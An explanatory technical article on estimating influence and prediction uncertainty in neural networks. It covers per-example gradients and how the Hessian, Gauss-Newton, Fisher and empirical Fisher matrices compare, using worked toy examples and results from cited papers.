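# Influence and uncertainty estimates from per-example gradients, and the curvature approximations behind them

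## What per-example gradients and curvature measure

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training sets them so that the network's error on a collection of examples is small. The per-example gradient is a list of slopes, one for each parameter, that measure how the error on a single training example would change if that parameter moved slightly. Researchers combine these gradients with the curvature of the error around the trained parameters to estimate two quantities that would otherwise require training the network many times. An example's influence is how a prediction would change without that example. A prediction's uncertainty is how much it could vary because the data leave the parameters partly undetermined. Both estimates come from one short formula in classical statistics. Most of the difficulty is in the curvature, which is far too large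 to write down for a modern network, so researchers approximate it, often from the per-example gradients themselves.

### The loss of one example and its gradient

A network's parameters form a vector θ of p numbers. Given an input x, the network assigns a probability Pr(y | x, θ) to each possible output y. The loss on a training example is usually the negative log-likelihood, −log Pr(y | x, θ), where y is the example's label. This loss is 0.11 if the network gives the label a probability of 0.9, and 4.6 if it gives a probability of 0.01. A language model's loss on a passage is the sum of these terms over the passage's tokens, the word-pieces that the model predicts one after another. For a numerical output with Gaussian noise of variance 1, the negative log-likelihood is half the squared error plus a constant. The goal of training is to find the parameters θ* that minimise the average loss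 over the N training examples.

The gradient gᵢ of example i is the vector of p slopes of that example's loss at θ*. A small step δ in the parameters changes that loss by about gᵢᵀδ, which is each slope multiplied by the matching component of δ, summed over all p parameters.

At a minimum of the average loss, the per-example gradients average to zero, since otherwise a small step would still lower the loss. The individual gradients are usually not zero. For example, a model with a single parameter c, which it outputs for every input, might be trained on two examples with labels +1 and −1. With half the squared error as the loss, the best value is c = 0, where the gradients are −1 and +1. Their average is 0, but the average of their squares, called the second moment, is 1. If the labels were +3 and −3 instead, the trained parameter and the average gradient would still be 0, but the second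 moment would be 9, so it distinguishes the two training sets while the mean gradient does not.

With more than one parameter, the outer product gᵢgᵢᵀ replaces the square. It is a p-by-p matrix whose entry in row j and column k is the product of the jth and kth slopes. Its average over the examples measures how far their gradients spread along each direction in parameter space, including directions that mix several parameters.

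*ZEMA* (2026), a paper on a training algorithm, points out that ordinary training loses the spread across examples as soon as the backward pass, the step that computes gradients, sums over a batch. Running one backward pass per example would preserve it, but according to *Efficient Per-Example Gradient Computations* (2015), this performs very poorly because backpropagation gets its speed from handling a whole batch in parallel.

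### The Hessian, steep directions and flat ones

Since the average gradient vanishes at θ*, it gives no hint of how fast the loss rises as the parameters move away. The second derivatives do. The Hessian H is the p-by-p matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and close to the minimum

L(θ) ≈ L(θ*) + ½ (θ − θ*)ᵀ H (θ − θ*).

This is the quadratic approximation: it replaces the loss surface with a bowl.

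For example, suppose a model predicts a patient's response to a drug from the patient's clinic alone. Parameter a is its prediction for a large clinic with 98 patients, and parameter b is its prediction for a small clinic with 2 patients, whose responses are the +1 and −1 from before. The loss is again half the squared error, so training sets a to the large clinic's average response and b to 0. No patient's loss depends on both parameters, so the off-diagonal entries of the matrix H are zero. The diagonal entries are the fractions of patients at each clinic, 0.98 for a and 0.02 for b.

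An eigenvector of H is a direction along which the bowl curves independently of the other directions. Its eigenvalue h is the curvature in that direction, so a step of length t along it raises the average loss by ½ht². In the clinic model, the eigenvectors point along the two parameters, a and b. The direction of b is flatter, so b can move seven times as far as a (the square root of 0.98/0.02) for the same rise in loss. In a real network, an eigenvector usually mixes many parameters, and some directions are completely flat. For example, if two parameters affect the predictions only through their sum, raising one and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the predictions unchanged, so the eigenvalue for that direction is zero.

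The two patients at the small clinic have gradients of −1 and +1 in the b entry, so the b entry of the average outer product over all 100 patients is 0.02, the same as in the Hessian. Gradient outer products can replace second derivatives because the two agree on average when the scatter of the labels matches the model's noise assumption. They disagree when the scatter is different. With labels of +3 and −3, for example, the outer-product entry would be 0.18, while the Hessian entry would still be 0.02.

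### Why the inverse matters

Removing a training example tilts the loss surface slightly, which moves the minimum. In one dimension, the distance it moves depends on the slope of the tilt divided by the curvature. In many dimensions, the division becomes multiplication by H⁻¹, which divides the gradient's component along each eigenvector by the corresponding eigenvalue h. A gradient component of a given size therefore moves the parameters further along directions of low curvature.

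Noise in the labels also shifts the minimum of the loss, most of all in flat directions, so the data determine those directions poorly. MacKay's *Bayesian Model Comparison and Backprop Nets* uses this to count how many parameters the data determine. A direction with total curvature k from the data adds k/(k + α) to the count, where α is the strength of a penalty that keeps the parameters small. With α = 1, the large clinic's parameter adds 98/99 and the small clinic's adds 2/3.

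*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) describes the inverse Hessian as a measure of the "resistance" that the other training points offer when one is removed. To test the effect of leaving it out, Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression, a linear classifier, to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, and scored the training images for their effect on one test image of a 7. Without the inverse Hessian, every training 7 looked helpful and every training 1 looked harmful. This pattern is an artefact of the pixel values, which are never negative. Any two images therefore have a non-negative inner product, and the label alone determines the sign of the score. In fact, many of the harmful training images were 7s that looked very different from the test image to the model, and comparing gradients without the inverse Hessian cannot identify them.

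### One expression for influence and variance

Both estimates have the form

uᵀ C⁻¹ v,

where C is a curvature matrix and u and v are gradients.

For influence, u is the gradient of the loss on a query, the test input whose prediction we want to explain, and v is the gradient gᵢ of a training example. C⁻¹v is the direction the parameters would shift if that example were removed, and the product with u converts that shift into a change in the query's loss. For uncertainty, u and v are both the gradient of the prediction rather than the loss, so no label is needed. The expression measures how much the prediction varies when the parameters vary as much as the data allow.

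We can check the estimate by hand in the clinic model. Suppose the query is a new patient at the small clinic with a response of +1, and we remove the training patient whose response was also +1. Both gradients are −1 in the b entry, so the score is (−1)(1/0.02)(−1) = 50. Dividing by N = 100 predicts that the query's loss will rise by 0.5. It actually rises by 1.5, because b drops to −1. The estimate is too low because the removed patient supplied half of the curvature in b, but the formula still uses the old curvature. The formula also treats the query's loss as linear in b, which is inaccurate for so large a change. The approximation is accurate when many examples contribute to the curvature. At the large clinic, for a query and a training patient who both lie 1 above the average, the predicted rise is 0.0102 and the true rise is 0.0104.

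For the variance, C is the total curvature, which is N times the average, so it is 98 for a and 2 for b. The variance of a prediction is then 1/98 at the large clinic and 1/2 at the small one, the same as for the mean of 98 or 2 measurements with unit noise. The variance does not depend on the labels, so it is 1/2 at the small clinic whether the two patients there responded with ±1 or ±3. Grasselli, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling*, find that the direct uncertainty formulas for linear regression, Gaussian processes and neural networks all share this expression, multiplied by an adjustable factor that practitioners calibrate on held-out data.

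*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2025) derives why the same expression measures both influence and uncertainty. The Laplace approximation treats the parameters as having a Gaussian distribution centred on θ*, with the inverse of the total Hessian as its covariance. Under this distribution, the covariance between the query's loss and the training example's loss equals the influence expression to leading order. A training example therefore matters to a query to the extent that their losses rise and fall together across plausible parameter settings. When the same quantity takes both places in the covariance, the result is that quantity's variance, which measures its uncertainty.

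The derivation requires an invertible Hessian, which Kreer and colleagues say deep networks do not have. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) repeats the derivation with a positive constant added to the curvature, and presents the result only as geometric intuition.

### Signs and averages

Published influence formulas differ in sign and in factors of N. Koh and Liang give an example a small extra weight ε and differentiate the query's loss with respect to ε. Their formula has a minus sign in front because more weight on a helpful example lowers the loss. Removing the example corresponds to ε = −1/N, so the two minus signs cancel. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) omits the minus sign, so a positive score predicts a higher query loss after removal.

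The clinic calculation and all influence scores from here on use this last convention. H is the average over the N training examples, and the score divided by N is the predicted change in loss. Other current work uses different conventions. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) also averages the Hessian, but weights the example by ε/N, so removal means ε = −1. Kreer and colleagues keep the minus sign and use the total Hessian, whose inverse already contains the factor 1/N.

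### Where the method comes from

Statisticians developed both uses well before anyone applied them to neural networks. Jaeckel (1972), in *The Infinitesimal Jackknife*, a Bell Laboratories memorandum, estimated the variance of an estimate by giving one observation slightly less weight than the others instead of deleting it. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, studied the derivative of an estimator with respect to the data distribution to assess how robust the estimator is. Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, measured how far a fitted regression moves when one data point is removed, relative to the fit's confidence region. The same matrix is used to compute both the shift and the region. Cook's example shows that a data point that fits poorly doesn't necessarily have much influence. In a well-known set of employment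 figures for 1947 to 1962, dropping 1951 moved the estimate to the edge of its 35% confidence region. Dropping 1956, the year with the largest studentized residual (the misfit relative to its standard error), had much less effect.

MacKay (1992), in *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks*, extended the variance estimates to neural networks, with error bars on both the parameters and the outputs. *Exact Calculation of the Hessian Matrix for the Multilayer Perceptron*, in the same volume of *Neural Computation*, already listed both uses: error bars on a network's outputs, and fast retraining after a small change in the training data. In 2017, Koh and Liang brought influence scores to deep learning by showing how to estimate them from gradients and Hessian-vector products. By November 2026, Sindlinger and colleagues were testing influence scores on language models they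 had trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens.

### Why nobody stores the matrix

For a network with a billion parameters, C has 10¹⁸ entries. At four bytes each, they take up four exabytes, or about half that if we use the matrix's symmetry. Even a network with a million parameters, tiny by current standards, needs four terabytes. According to Koh and Liang, forming and inverting the matrix takes on the order of Np² + p³ operations, and for a billion parameters the p³ term alone is 10²⁷.

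The shared expression, however, requires only C⁻¹v, a vector of p numbers, rather than the whole inverse. This vector is called an inverse-Hessian-vector product when C is the Hessian. *Position* (2025), a paper on software for curvature matrices, notes that second-order training methods such as Newton's method need the same kind of product, and many of the techniques for estimating influence and uncertainty come from work on those methods.

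Even with unlimited memory, the Hessian would be a problem, because the quadratic bowl assumes that training stopped at a true minimum where every eigenvalue is positive. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that neural networks usually violate this assumption, because developers rarely train them to convergence and their loss surfaces often have flat or downward-curving directions. H has no inverse if any eigenvalue is zero. A negative eigenvalue reverses the predicted shift along its direction and can make the computed variance of a prediction negative.

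## Replacing the Hessian with the Fisher or the generalised Gauss-Newton matrix

To avoid negative eigenvalues, researchers usually replace the Hessian H with the generalised Gauss-Newton (GGN) matrix G. G is the Hessian we get if we treat the network as linear in its parameters around their trained values. For squared error and for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, G equals the Fisher matrix F, which is an average of gradient outer products. The error from this replacement depends on the residual term R, the part of the Hessian that G omits.

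### Splitting the Hessian in two

The loss on one example is a composition of two functions. The network f(x, θ) turns the input into M outputs, and a loss function compares those outputs with the label. In a classifier, the outputs are logits, raw scores that the softmax function converts into probabilities. Three derivatives are needed for each example i:

- Jᵢ, the Jacobian, is the M-by-p matrix of slopes of the outputs with respect to the parameters.
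- rᵢ is the vector of M slopes of the loss with respect to the outputs.
- Bᵢ is the M-by-M matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs.

For half the squared error, rᵢ is the residual f(xᵢ, θ) − yᵢ and Bᵢ is the identity matrix. For cross-entropy, the negative log-likelihood of the label, rᵢ is the vector of predicted probabilities πᵢ minus the one-hot vector for the correct label, and Bᵢ = diag(πᵢ) − πᵢπᵢᵀ.

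By the chain rule, the per-example gradient is gᵢ = Jᵢᵀrᵢ. Both factors change with θ, so differentiating again gives two terms. Averaged over the examples, they are

H = (1/N) Σᵢ JᵢᵀBᵢJᵢ + (1/N) Σᵢ Σₘ rᵢₘ ∇²fₘ(xᵢ, θ) = G + R,

where rᵢₘ is the mth entry of rᵢ and ∇²fₘ is the p-by-p matrix of second derivatives of the mth output. G contains the curvature of the loss function. R contains the curvature of the network, weighted by how far each output is from where the loss would like it. If we replace the network with its linear approximation at θ*, the Jacobians become constant, R disappears, and G is the exact Hessian.

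For example, suppose a model with one parameter outputs f = θ² for every input and is trained on two examples, with half the squared error as the loss. At θ = 1, the output is 1, its slope is 2 and its second derivative is 2. Summed over the two examples, G is 2² + 2² = 8, whatever the targets are. If the targets are 1.1 and 0.9, the residuals are −0.1 and 0.1, so R = 2(−0.1) + 2(0.1) = 0 and H = 8. If both targets are 4, the residuals are both −3, so R = −12 and H = −4. The loss then curves downwards, but G still gives a curvature of +8. The first pair of targets puts the minimum at θ = 1, but the second puts it at θ = 2, so in that case the optimiser would only pass through θ = 1.

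### Why G has no negative eigenvalues

The curvature of G along any direction v is

vᵀGv = (1/N) Σᵢ (Jᵢv)ᵀBᵢ(Jᵢv).

Here Jᵢv is the change in the outputs for a small step v. If the loss is convex in the outputs, no Bᵢ has a negative eigenvalue, so every term in the sum is zero or positive. Squared error and cross-entropy are convex in the outputs, even though a deep network's loss is far from convex in the parameters. Some other losses are not convex in the outputs, such as the negative log-likelihood of a regression network that outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s. This loss contains log s + (y − μ)²/(2s²), and its second derivative in s is −1/s² when μ = y, so Bᵢ has a negative eigenvalue.

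G can still have zero eigenvalues, because its rank is at most NM, the number of examples times the number of outputs, and some directions may leave every training output unchanged. It therefore needs damping, a positive constant λ added to the diagonal, to be invertible. Any positive λ is enough in principle for G, but for the Hessian λ must exceed the size of the most negative eigenvalue. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024) have to assume this condition when they derive influence scores from the Hessian in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*.

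Martens (2014), in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, suggests that G is also easier than the Hessian to estimate from a subset of the data. Each example's contribution to G is non-negative in every direction, so contributions from different examples cannot cancel. The Hessian can sum large positive and negative terms, which makes it harder to estimate. Martens also warns against treating G as a cautious upper bound on the Hessian, because R can add positive curvature as well as negative.

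### G depends on where the network ends and the loss begins

The Gauss-Newton matrix originally applied only to least squares. Schraudolph generalised it in 2002 to any loss that is convex in the outputs, but the general definition doesn't specify where the network ends and the loss begins. Moving this boundary changes the Gauss-Newton matrix G, because G includes the curvature of the loss part and omits the curvature of the network part. The Hessian H stays the same, because the two parts still compose to the same overall loss.

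Suppose a two-label classifier has one parameter, the logit of label 1, and gives that label a probability of 0.9. If the network part ends at the logit, G is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, which equals the Hessian because the logit is linear in the parameter. If the network part ends at the probability π instead, the loss part for an example with label 1 is −log π, so G is (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 and R is the remaining 0.08.

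Martens reports Schraudolph's advice to put as much of the calculation as possible into the loss part while keeping that part convex. In practice, this means treating the softmax as part of the loss. Moving more of the network into the loss part can remove G's advantage over H. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019) describes the extreme case, in which the loss part contains the entire network, so G equals H and has any negative eigenvalues that H has.

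The choice matters for influence scores in current use. *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models* (Mlodozeniec, Immer and colleagues, 2024) compares two versions of G for diffusion models, which generate images by learning to predict the noise added to them. The first version treats the predicted noise as the network's output, and it equals the Hessian when that prediction is linear in the parameters. The second treats the exponential of the negative loss as the output, which yields the average outer product of gradients at the observed labels. It equals the Hessian only when that exponential is linear in the parameters, a much stricter condition. Mlodozeniec and colleagues chose the first version, whereas several earlier attribution methods for diffusion models had in effect used the second.

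### Why the Fisher equals G

The Fisher matrix is the average outer product of log-likelihood gradients, with labels drawn from the model's own predictions at the training inputs:

F = (1/N) Σᵢ E[∇log Pr(y | xᵢ, θ) ∇log Pr(y | xᵢ, θ)ᵀ], where y follows Pr(y | xᵢ, θ).

In the clinic model, this means replacing each patient's response with a random draw that has unit variance around the prediction. The average squared gradient per patient is then 1 regardless of the observed responses, so the Fisher entry for the small clinic is 0.02, the same as the Hessian entry.

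The general proof takes three steps. Write rᵢ(y) for the slopes of the loss with respect to the outputs when the label is y.

1. The log-likelihood gradient is −Jᵢᵀrᵢ(y). The Jacobian doesn't depend on the label, so F = (1/N) Σᵢ JᵢᵀE[rᵢ(y)rᵢ(y)ᵀ]Jᵢ.
2. The second derivative of −log Pr with respect to the outputs is rᵢ(y)rᵢ(y)ᵀ − ∇²Pr/Pr. When we average over labels with weights Pr, the last term becomes −∇²(Σ Pr). The probabilities always sum to 1, so this is zero. The expected outer product therefore equals the expected second derivative.
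3. For an exponential-family loss whose outputs are the natural parameters, −log Pr has the form A(z) − zᵀT(y) plus a term that doesn't involve the outputs z. The label appears only in a part that is linear in z, so the second derivative is the same for every label. Its expectation is simply Bᵢ, and F = (1/N) Σᵢ JᵢᵀBᵢJᵢ = G.

We can check this for the two common losses. With squared error, rᵢ(y) is Gaussian noise with mean zero and unit variance, so its expected outer product is the identity. With cross-entropy, rᵢ(y) is the predicted probabilities minus a randomly chosen label vector, and its covariance is diag(πᵢ) − πᵢπᵢᵀ. The equality fails for the network that outputs a mean and a standard deviation, because the second derivative in s depends on y.

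Kunstner and colleagues trace this equality through Heskes (2000) for squared error, Pascanu and Bengio (2014) for cross-entropy and Martens for exponential families in general. They note that statisticians already knew it from a fitting method called Fisher scoring. Dauphin, Agarwala and Mobahi (2024), in *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization*, explain it by treating F as the Hessian we would get, on average, if the model had generated the labels itself. The slopes rᵢ(y) would then average to zero at every input, and so R would too. The equality is not evidence that F captures the network's own curvature, because neither F nor the generalised Gauss-Newton matrix contains it.

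### Two ways to compute it

The exact method computes the Jacobian for each input and combines it with Bᵢ, which is equivalent to summing over every possible label, weighted by its probability. In the two-label classifier, the squared gradient is 0.01 for label 1 and 0.81 for label 0, so F = 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09. The amount of computation grows with the number of outputs. A language model has one output for every token in its vocabulary, often more than 100,000, and even a diffusion model for CIFAR's small 32-by-32 colour images has 3,072. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found it infeasible to compute explicit Jacobians for the diffusion model.

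The method that needs less computation draws one label per input from the model's predictions, computes the gradient for that label, and takes its outer product. For their diffusion models, Mlodozeniec and colleagues draw the target noise from a Gaussian centred on the network's prediction. A one-label estimate is right on average but noisy. For one input in the two-label classifier, it is 0.01 nine times out of ten and 0.81 otherwise, so it becomes accurate only when averaged over many inputs. Drawing several labels per input reduces the noise, but Kunstner and colleagues point out that a straightforward implementation repeats the backward pass through the network, the step that takes the most computation, for each draw.

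Some implementations use the model's most likely label instead of a random draw. This removes the sampling noise but introduces a bias. In the two-label classifier, the estimate is always 0.01, a ninth of the correct value. With squared error, the most likely label is the prediction itself, so the gradient and the estimated Fisher matrix are always zero.

Many calculations need only the product Gv for some vector v. Schraudolph showed how to compute it without forming G or any Jacobian. A linearised forward pass gives Jᵢv, multiplying that by Bᵢ takes little compute, and an ordinary backward pass multiplies the result by Jᵢᵀ. According to Martens, this takes close to the same amount of compute as standard backpropagation. The product is exact for the examples used and doesn't require sampling labels.

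### When the residual term is small

R is a sum of products, so it vanishes if the slopes rᵢ are all zero or if the second derivatives of the outputs are all zero. A perfect fit to the training data makes the slopes zero, but reaching a minimum of the loss doesn't necessarily do so, because only the average gradient has to be zero there.

For cross-entropy, a close fit is weaker evidence that R is negligible than it is for squared error. When the two-label classifier's probability for the correct label rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the size of the loss's slope falls from 0.1 to 0.01, but the output curvature Bᵢ also falls, from 0.09 to 0.0099. G shrinks along with R, so R can be tiny and still be a sizeable fraction of the Hessian.

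Noisy labels alone don't necessarily make R large. If the model's predicted distribution is correct, the slopes at each input average to zero over repeated draws of the label, so with enough data their contributions to R largely cancel. At θ = 1, the θ² model fits targets of 3 and −1 poorly, but the residuals of −2 and 2 cancel and H is again 8. Systematic errors, where the model is wrong in the same direction for many similar inputs, do not cancel.

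The second derivatives are zero when the outputs are linear in the parameters. This is true of linear and logistic regression, the clinic model, and the last layer of a network when the earlier layers stay fixed. With suitable starting values and a small learning rate, the outputs of a very wide network stay close to a linear approximation around the initial parameters throughout training.

In networks with ReLU activations, which pass positive numbers unchanged and set negative ones to zero, H and G coincide within a layer but can differ across layers. Martens states that they coincide wherever H exists, because the activation itself has no curvature. *Better Hessians Matter* gives a counterexample with two layers of one weight each, f = w₂ReLU(w₁x). The output is piecewise linear in either weight alone, so both pure second derivatives are zero. But the mixed derivative is x whenever the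 unit is active, because the two weights multiply each other.

With w₁ = w₂ = x = 1 and a target of 0, the residual is 1 and the matrices are

G = [1 1; 1 1], R = [0 1; 1 0], H = [1 2; 2 1],

with a semicolon separating the rows. The diagonal entries of G and H agree, but the eigenvalues of G are 2 and 0, and those of H are 3 and −1. A method that treats each layer separately therefore loses nothing within a layer by using G in a ReLU network, but it has already discarded the curvature between layers.

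Smooth activations such as GELU, a rounded version of ReLU, have non-zero second derivatives, so R is generally non-zero within layers too. For ReLU, Dauphin and colleagues describe the second derivative as a spike at an input of zero, which software replaces with zero. A finite change in the parameters can still push a unit across that point and change the network's slope, and neither H nor G, computed before the change, accounts for this.

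In transformers, R is zero for some weights but not for others. Ormaniec, Dangel and Singh (2024) derived the Hessian of a single self-attention layer with squared error in *What Does It Mean to Be a Transformer?*. The block of R for the value weights, which determine what information each token passes on, is zero. The blocks for the query and key weights, which determine how much tokens attend to one another, are non-zero because the attention softmax is curved. *Closing the Curvature Gap* (2025) derives the Hessian of a full transformer block and finds a non-zero mixed term between the two weight matrices of the feed-forward part, for the same reason as in the two-weight example.

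### A bound on the error, and what it leaves out

Suppose β bounds the size of the second derivative of every output in every direction. Kunstner and colleagues then bound the difference between the total Hessian and the total GGN:

‖N(H − G)‖ ≤ β Σᵢ ‖rᵢ‖₁,

where ‖·‖ is the largest eigenvalue in absolute value and ‖rᵢ‖₁ adds up the absolute slopes for example i. Their printed statement squares the left-hand side, but the proof bounds the norm itself. The θ² model with both targets at 4 confirms this. There β = 2 and the absolute residuals sum to 6, so the bound is 12, exactly the size of R. The squared version would require 144 ≤ 12. *Stochastic and Noisy Oracles in Smooth Continuous Optimization* (2026) gives the unsquared bound for least squares, and observes that the approximation has no setting that a user could adjust to make it more accurate. With targets of 3 and −1, the bound is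 8 although R is zero, because it ignores cancellation.

The bound limits the absolute error, but influence and uncertainty estimates use the inverse, where relative error matters most. Take a model with two parameters, f = a + b²/2, at a = b = 0, and one example with a target of 0.01. The fit is nearly perfect, with a loss of 0.00005, but the curvature in b is 0 in G and −0.01 in H. Damping of 0.001 changes these to 0.001 and −0.009, so their inverses have opposite signs and differ ninefold in size.

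Rhee and Byun (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Accuracy and Indefinite Hessians*, prove that the Gauss-Newton matrix G can differ greatly from the Hessian even when the training loss is low. Their result holds throughout a family of least-squares problems with more parameters than outputs and a small ridge penalty, which acts like damping. They define the relative error as the largest difference between the two curvatures in any direction, as a fraction of the damped Gauss-Newton curvature. This error is below about 0.30 at every global minimum, but among the parameter settings with comparably low loss there is one where the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue and the error is at least 1.875. A low training loss alone therefore cannot justify replacing the Hessian with G when training stops early, as it usually does. The result is no objection to using G after complete convergence, because the point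 with the large error is not a minimum.

### Measurements in trained networks

Direct comparisons with the exact Hessian remain limited to small networks. *Better Hessians Matter* measured the approximation error in classifiers of 8-by-8 images of handwritten digits. The classifiers used tanh, a smooth activation, so that R, the part of the Hessian that the Gauss-Newton matrix omits, would not vanish within layers. The test multiplied a training gradient by an approximate inverse Hessian and then by the true Hessian, which would return the original gradient if the inverse were exact. The paper went from the Hessian to K-FAC, a much more compressed approximation, in steps and recorded how much of the total error each step added.

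| Network | Condition | Share of the error from replacing H with G |
|---|---|---|
| Depth 8, width 16 | 10 epochs | 3.52% |
| Depth 8, width 16 | 100 epochs | 2.59% |
| Depth 8, width 16 | 1,000 epochs | 0.04% |
| Depth 1, 100 epochs | width 32 | 1.32% |
| Depth 1, 100 epochs | width 64 | 3.79% |
| Depth 1, 100 epochs | width 128 | 9.23% |

We would expect the decline over training as the fit improves. The increase with width does not necessarily contradict the theory of very wide networks, because these are shares of a total that also changes, so R itself may not have grown. The calculation also discarded eigenvalues smaller than 0.0001 in size, which removes the flattest directions, where a small R can cause the most error. Even a small share can matter, since replacing the Hessian accounted for most of the loss of accuracy in the influence scores after 10 epochs.

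For larger networks, the evidence comes from training behaviour. Dauphin and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet with a penalty on the size of the gradient. Each update then includes the Hessian times the gradient, so R can affect training. Without the penalty, networks with ReLU and GELU activations both reached 76.8% test accuracy. As the penalty increased, accuracy rose with GELU and fell with ReLU. To test whether R was responsible, they changed only the second derivative that the software used, making it non-zero for ReLU and zero for GELU. This change determined whether the penalty was effective. R therefore contains information that matters when training a realistic network, although the experiment doesn't measure how large R is at the end of training.

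Other experiments show that training can do very well without R. In *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs*, Abreu, Kakade and colleagues (2025) trained language models of up to 150 million parameters with updates based on the full G rather than a compressed version. With very large batches, their method reached a target loss in 54 steps, against 292 for SOAP, an optimiser that uses a cheaper curvature estimate. A version that ignored all curvature between layers needed 78 steps. They did not test the exact Hessian, so the result shows that G works well for choosing training steps, but not how large R is.

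Best McKay, Wetton and colleagues (2026), in *Error whitening*, compared the two on smaller problems that included regression and physics simulation. Gauss-Newton training outperformed Newton's method with the full Hessian, even after they set the Hessian's negative eigenvalues to zero. They attribute this to the Gauss-Newton step moving the predictions as directly towards the targets as the network allows. With squared error and a network flexible enough to fit every example, all the residuals shrink at the same rate. The Hessian lacks this property, and they argue that including R can make a step worse. Their results support using G for optimisation in its own right, but an influence estimate has to predict a small shift in the minimum, which depends on the full H, including R.

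## The empirical Fisher and where it goes wrong

Anyone computing influence scores already has the per-example gradients gᵢ at the training labels, and can use them to avoid drawing labels from the model. The empirical Fisher is the average of their outer products:

E = (1/N) Σᵢ gᵢgᵢᵀ.

This is the formula for F with the observed label yᵢ in place of a label drawn from the model. For a network with one output and half the squared error as its loss, gᵢ = rᵢJᵢᵀ, so

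E = (1/N) Σᵢ rᵢ² JᵢᵀJᵢ, whereas F = G = (1/N) Σᵢ JᵢᵀJᵢ.

E weights each example by its squared residual, and most of its faults come from that factor.

### Why E is not a sample estimate of F

Kunstner and colleagues point out that E is not a sample estimate of F, despite its name, because the training labels are not draws from the model's predictions. In the two-label classifier that gives label 1 a probability of 0.9, one-draw estimates of F average to the correct 0.09. E always uses the training label. If that label is 1, E is 0.01, and extra computation doesn't bring it closer to 0.09. E would equal 0.09 if ten training examples shared this input and exactly one of them had label 0.

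The name also refers to different matrices in different fields:

| Inputs | Labels | Name in work close to statistics | Name in machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn from the true distribution | Drawn from the model | Fisher | No separate name |
| Training inputs | Drawn from the model | Empirical Fisher | Fisher (F here) |
| Training inputs | Training labels | No separate name | Empirical Fisher (E here) |

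Some machine-learning papers shorten the name further. *Fishers for Free?* (Li, Dangel and colleagues, 2025) calls the diagonal of E "the Fisher" in its experiments, because that is the usual choice in the applications it studies. The confusion has also affected software. According to Kunstner and colleagues, third parties have reimplemented K-FAC and elastic weight consolidation, a method that keeps a network from forgetting earlier tasks, with E in place of F. A paper that reports results with "the Fisher" may therefore have used either matrix, and readers can tell which only by checking where the labels came from.

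### A Gauss-Newton matrix with an unhelpful split

One argument for E is that it is a generalised Gauss-Newton matrix for a different split between the network part and the loss part. Suppose the network part ends at b, the probability of the observed label, so the loss part is −log b. The first derivative of −log b is −1/b, and the second is 1/b², the square of the first. The GGN for this split is therefore the average outer product of the loss gradients, which is E.

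Kunstner and colleagues accept the algebra but deny that it makes E a good approximation to the Hessian. With the usual split at the network's outputs, the term that the GGN omits vanishes as the fit becomes perfect, because the slopes of the loss part go to zero. With the split at b, the slope is −1/b, and its size is never below 1 because a probability is never above 1. The omitted term has no reason to vanish. For half the squared error, the part of example i's Hessian that E omits is

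(1 − rᵢ²) JᵢᵀJᵢ + rᵢ∇²f(xᵢ, θ).

When rᵢ = 0, this is JᵢᵀJᵢ, the example's entire contribution to the Hessian. So E loses all the curvature at the point where G becomes exact. Kunstner and colleagues propose tightening the definition of a GGN so that a split counts only if the slope of the loss part can, in principle, reach zero for each example. This would allow the usual split but rule out the one behind E.

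### Squared residuals as weights

The one-parameter model f = θ² shows how large the error can be. At θ = 1 its slope is 2, so G totals 8 over two training examples, whatever their targets are. With targets of 1.1 and 0.9, the residuals are −0.1 and 0.1 and the gradients are −0.2 and 0.2, so E totals 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08, a hundred times too small. With both targets at 4, the residuals are −3 and the gradients are −6, so E totals 72, nine times G. E is G multiplied by the squared residual, which is 0.01 in the first case and 9 in the second. The two matrices would agree if the residuals were ±1, because the model's assumed noise variance is 1.

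In classifiers, the distortion depends on how confidently the model predicts the training label. For the two-label classifier, an example whose label has probability π contributes (1 − π)² to E and π(1 − π) to F, a ratio of (1 − π)/π. The contributions are equal at π = 0.5. At π = 0.99, the contribution to E is 99 times too small. At π = 0.1, which might indicate a wrong label, it is nine times too large. Examples that the network has memorised therefore contribute almost nothing to E, and a few badly fitted ones can supply most of it.

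Inverting E turns these small contributions into large errors. Suppose a parameter affects only two training examples, both memorised, with slopes of 1 and residuals of 0.01 and −0.01. If we remove one example and retrain, the parameter moves by 0.01 to fit the other exactly. The total of F for this parameter is 2, which gives a predicted shift of 0.01/2 = 0.005, half the true value. The total of E is 0.0002, which gives a predicted shift of 0.01/0.0002 = 50. If the residuals were ten times smaller, the true shift would also be ten times smaller, but the shift predicted from E would be ten times larger.

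*An Improved Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem in training steps that multiply the gradient by E⁻¹. Such a step reduces every example's loss by the same amount if the network has more parameters than examples, the per-example gradients are linearly independent, and the damping is negligible. Examples that the network already fits well have tiny gradients and need a long step to achieve that reduction, so they dominate the update.

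By the same algebra, and under the same conditions, a training example's influence score for its own loss, divided by N, is 1. Using E, we would therefore predict that removing the example raises its loss by 1, whether that loss is now 5 or 0.0001. The score between any two different training examples is 0. (At an exact minimum the gradients sum to zero, so they are not quite independent, and the scores, divided by N, change by 1/N.) Only damping makes the self-influence scores differ from one another, so results based on E can depend heavily on the damping constant.

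### When E does approach F

Kunstner and colleagues show that a common defence of E, that it converges to F near a minimum, holds only under two further conditions. Some setting of the parameters must reproduce the true distribution of labels at every input, and there must be enough data for training to find that setting. The observed labels then behave like draws from the model, and E, F and H all converge to the same matrix.

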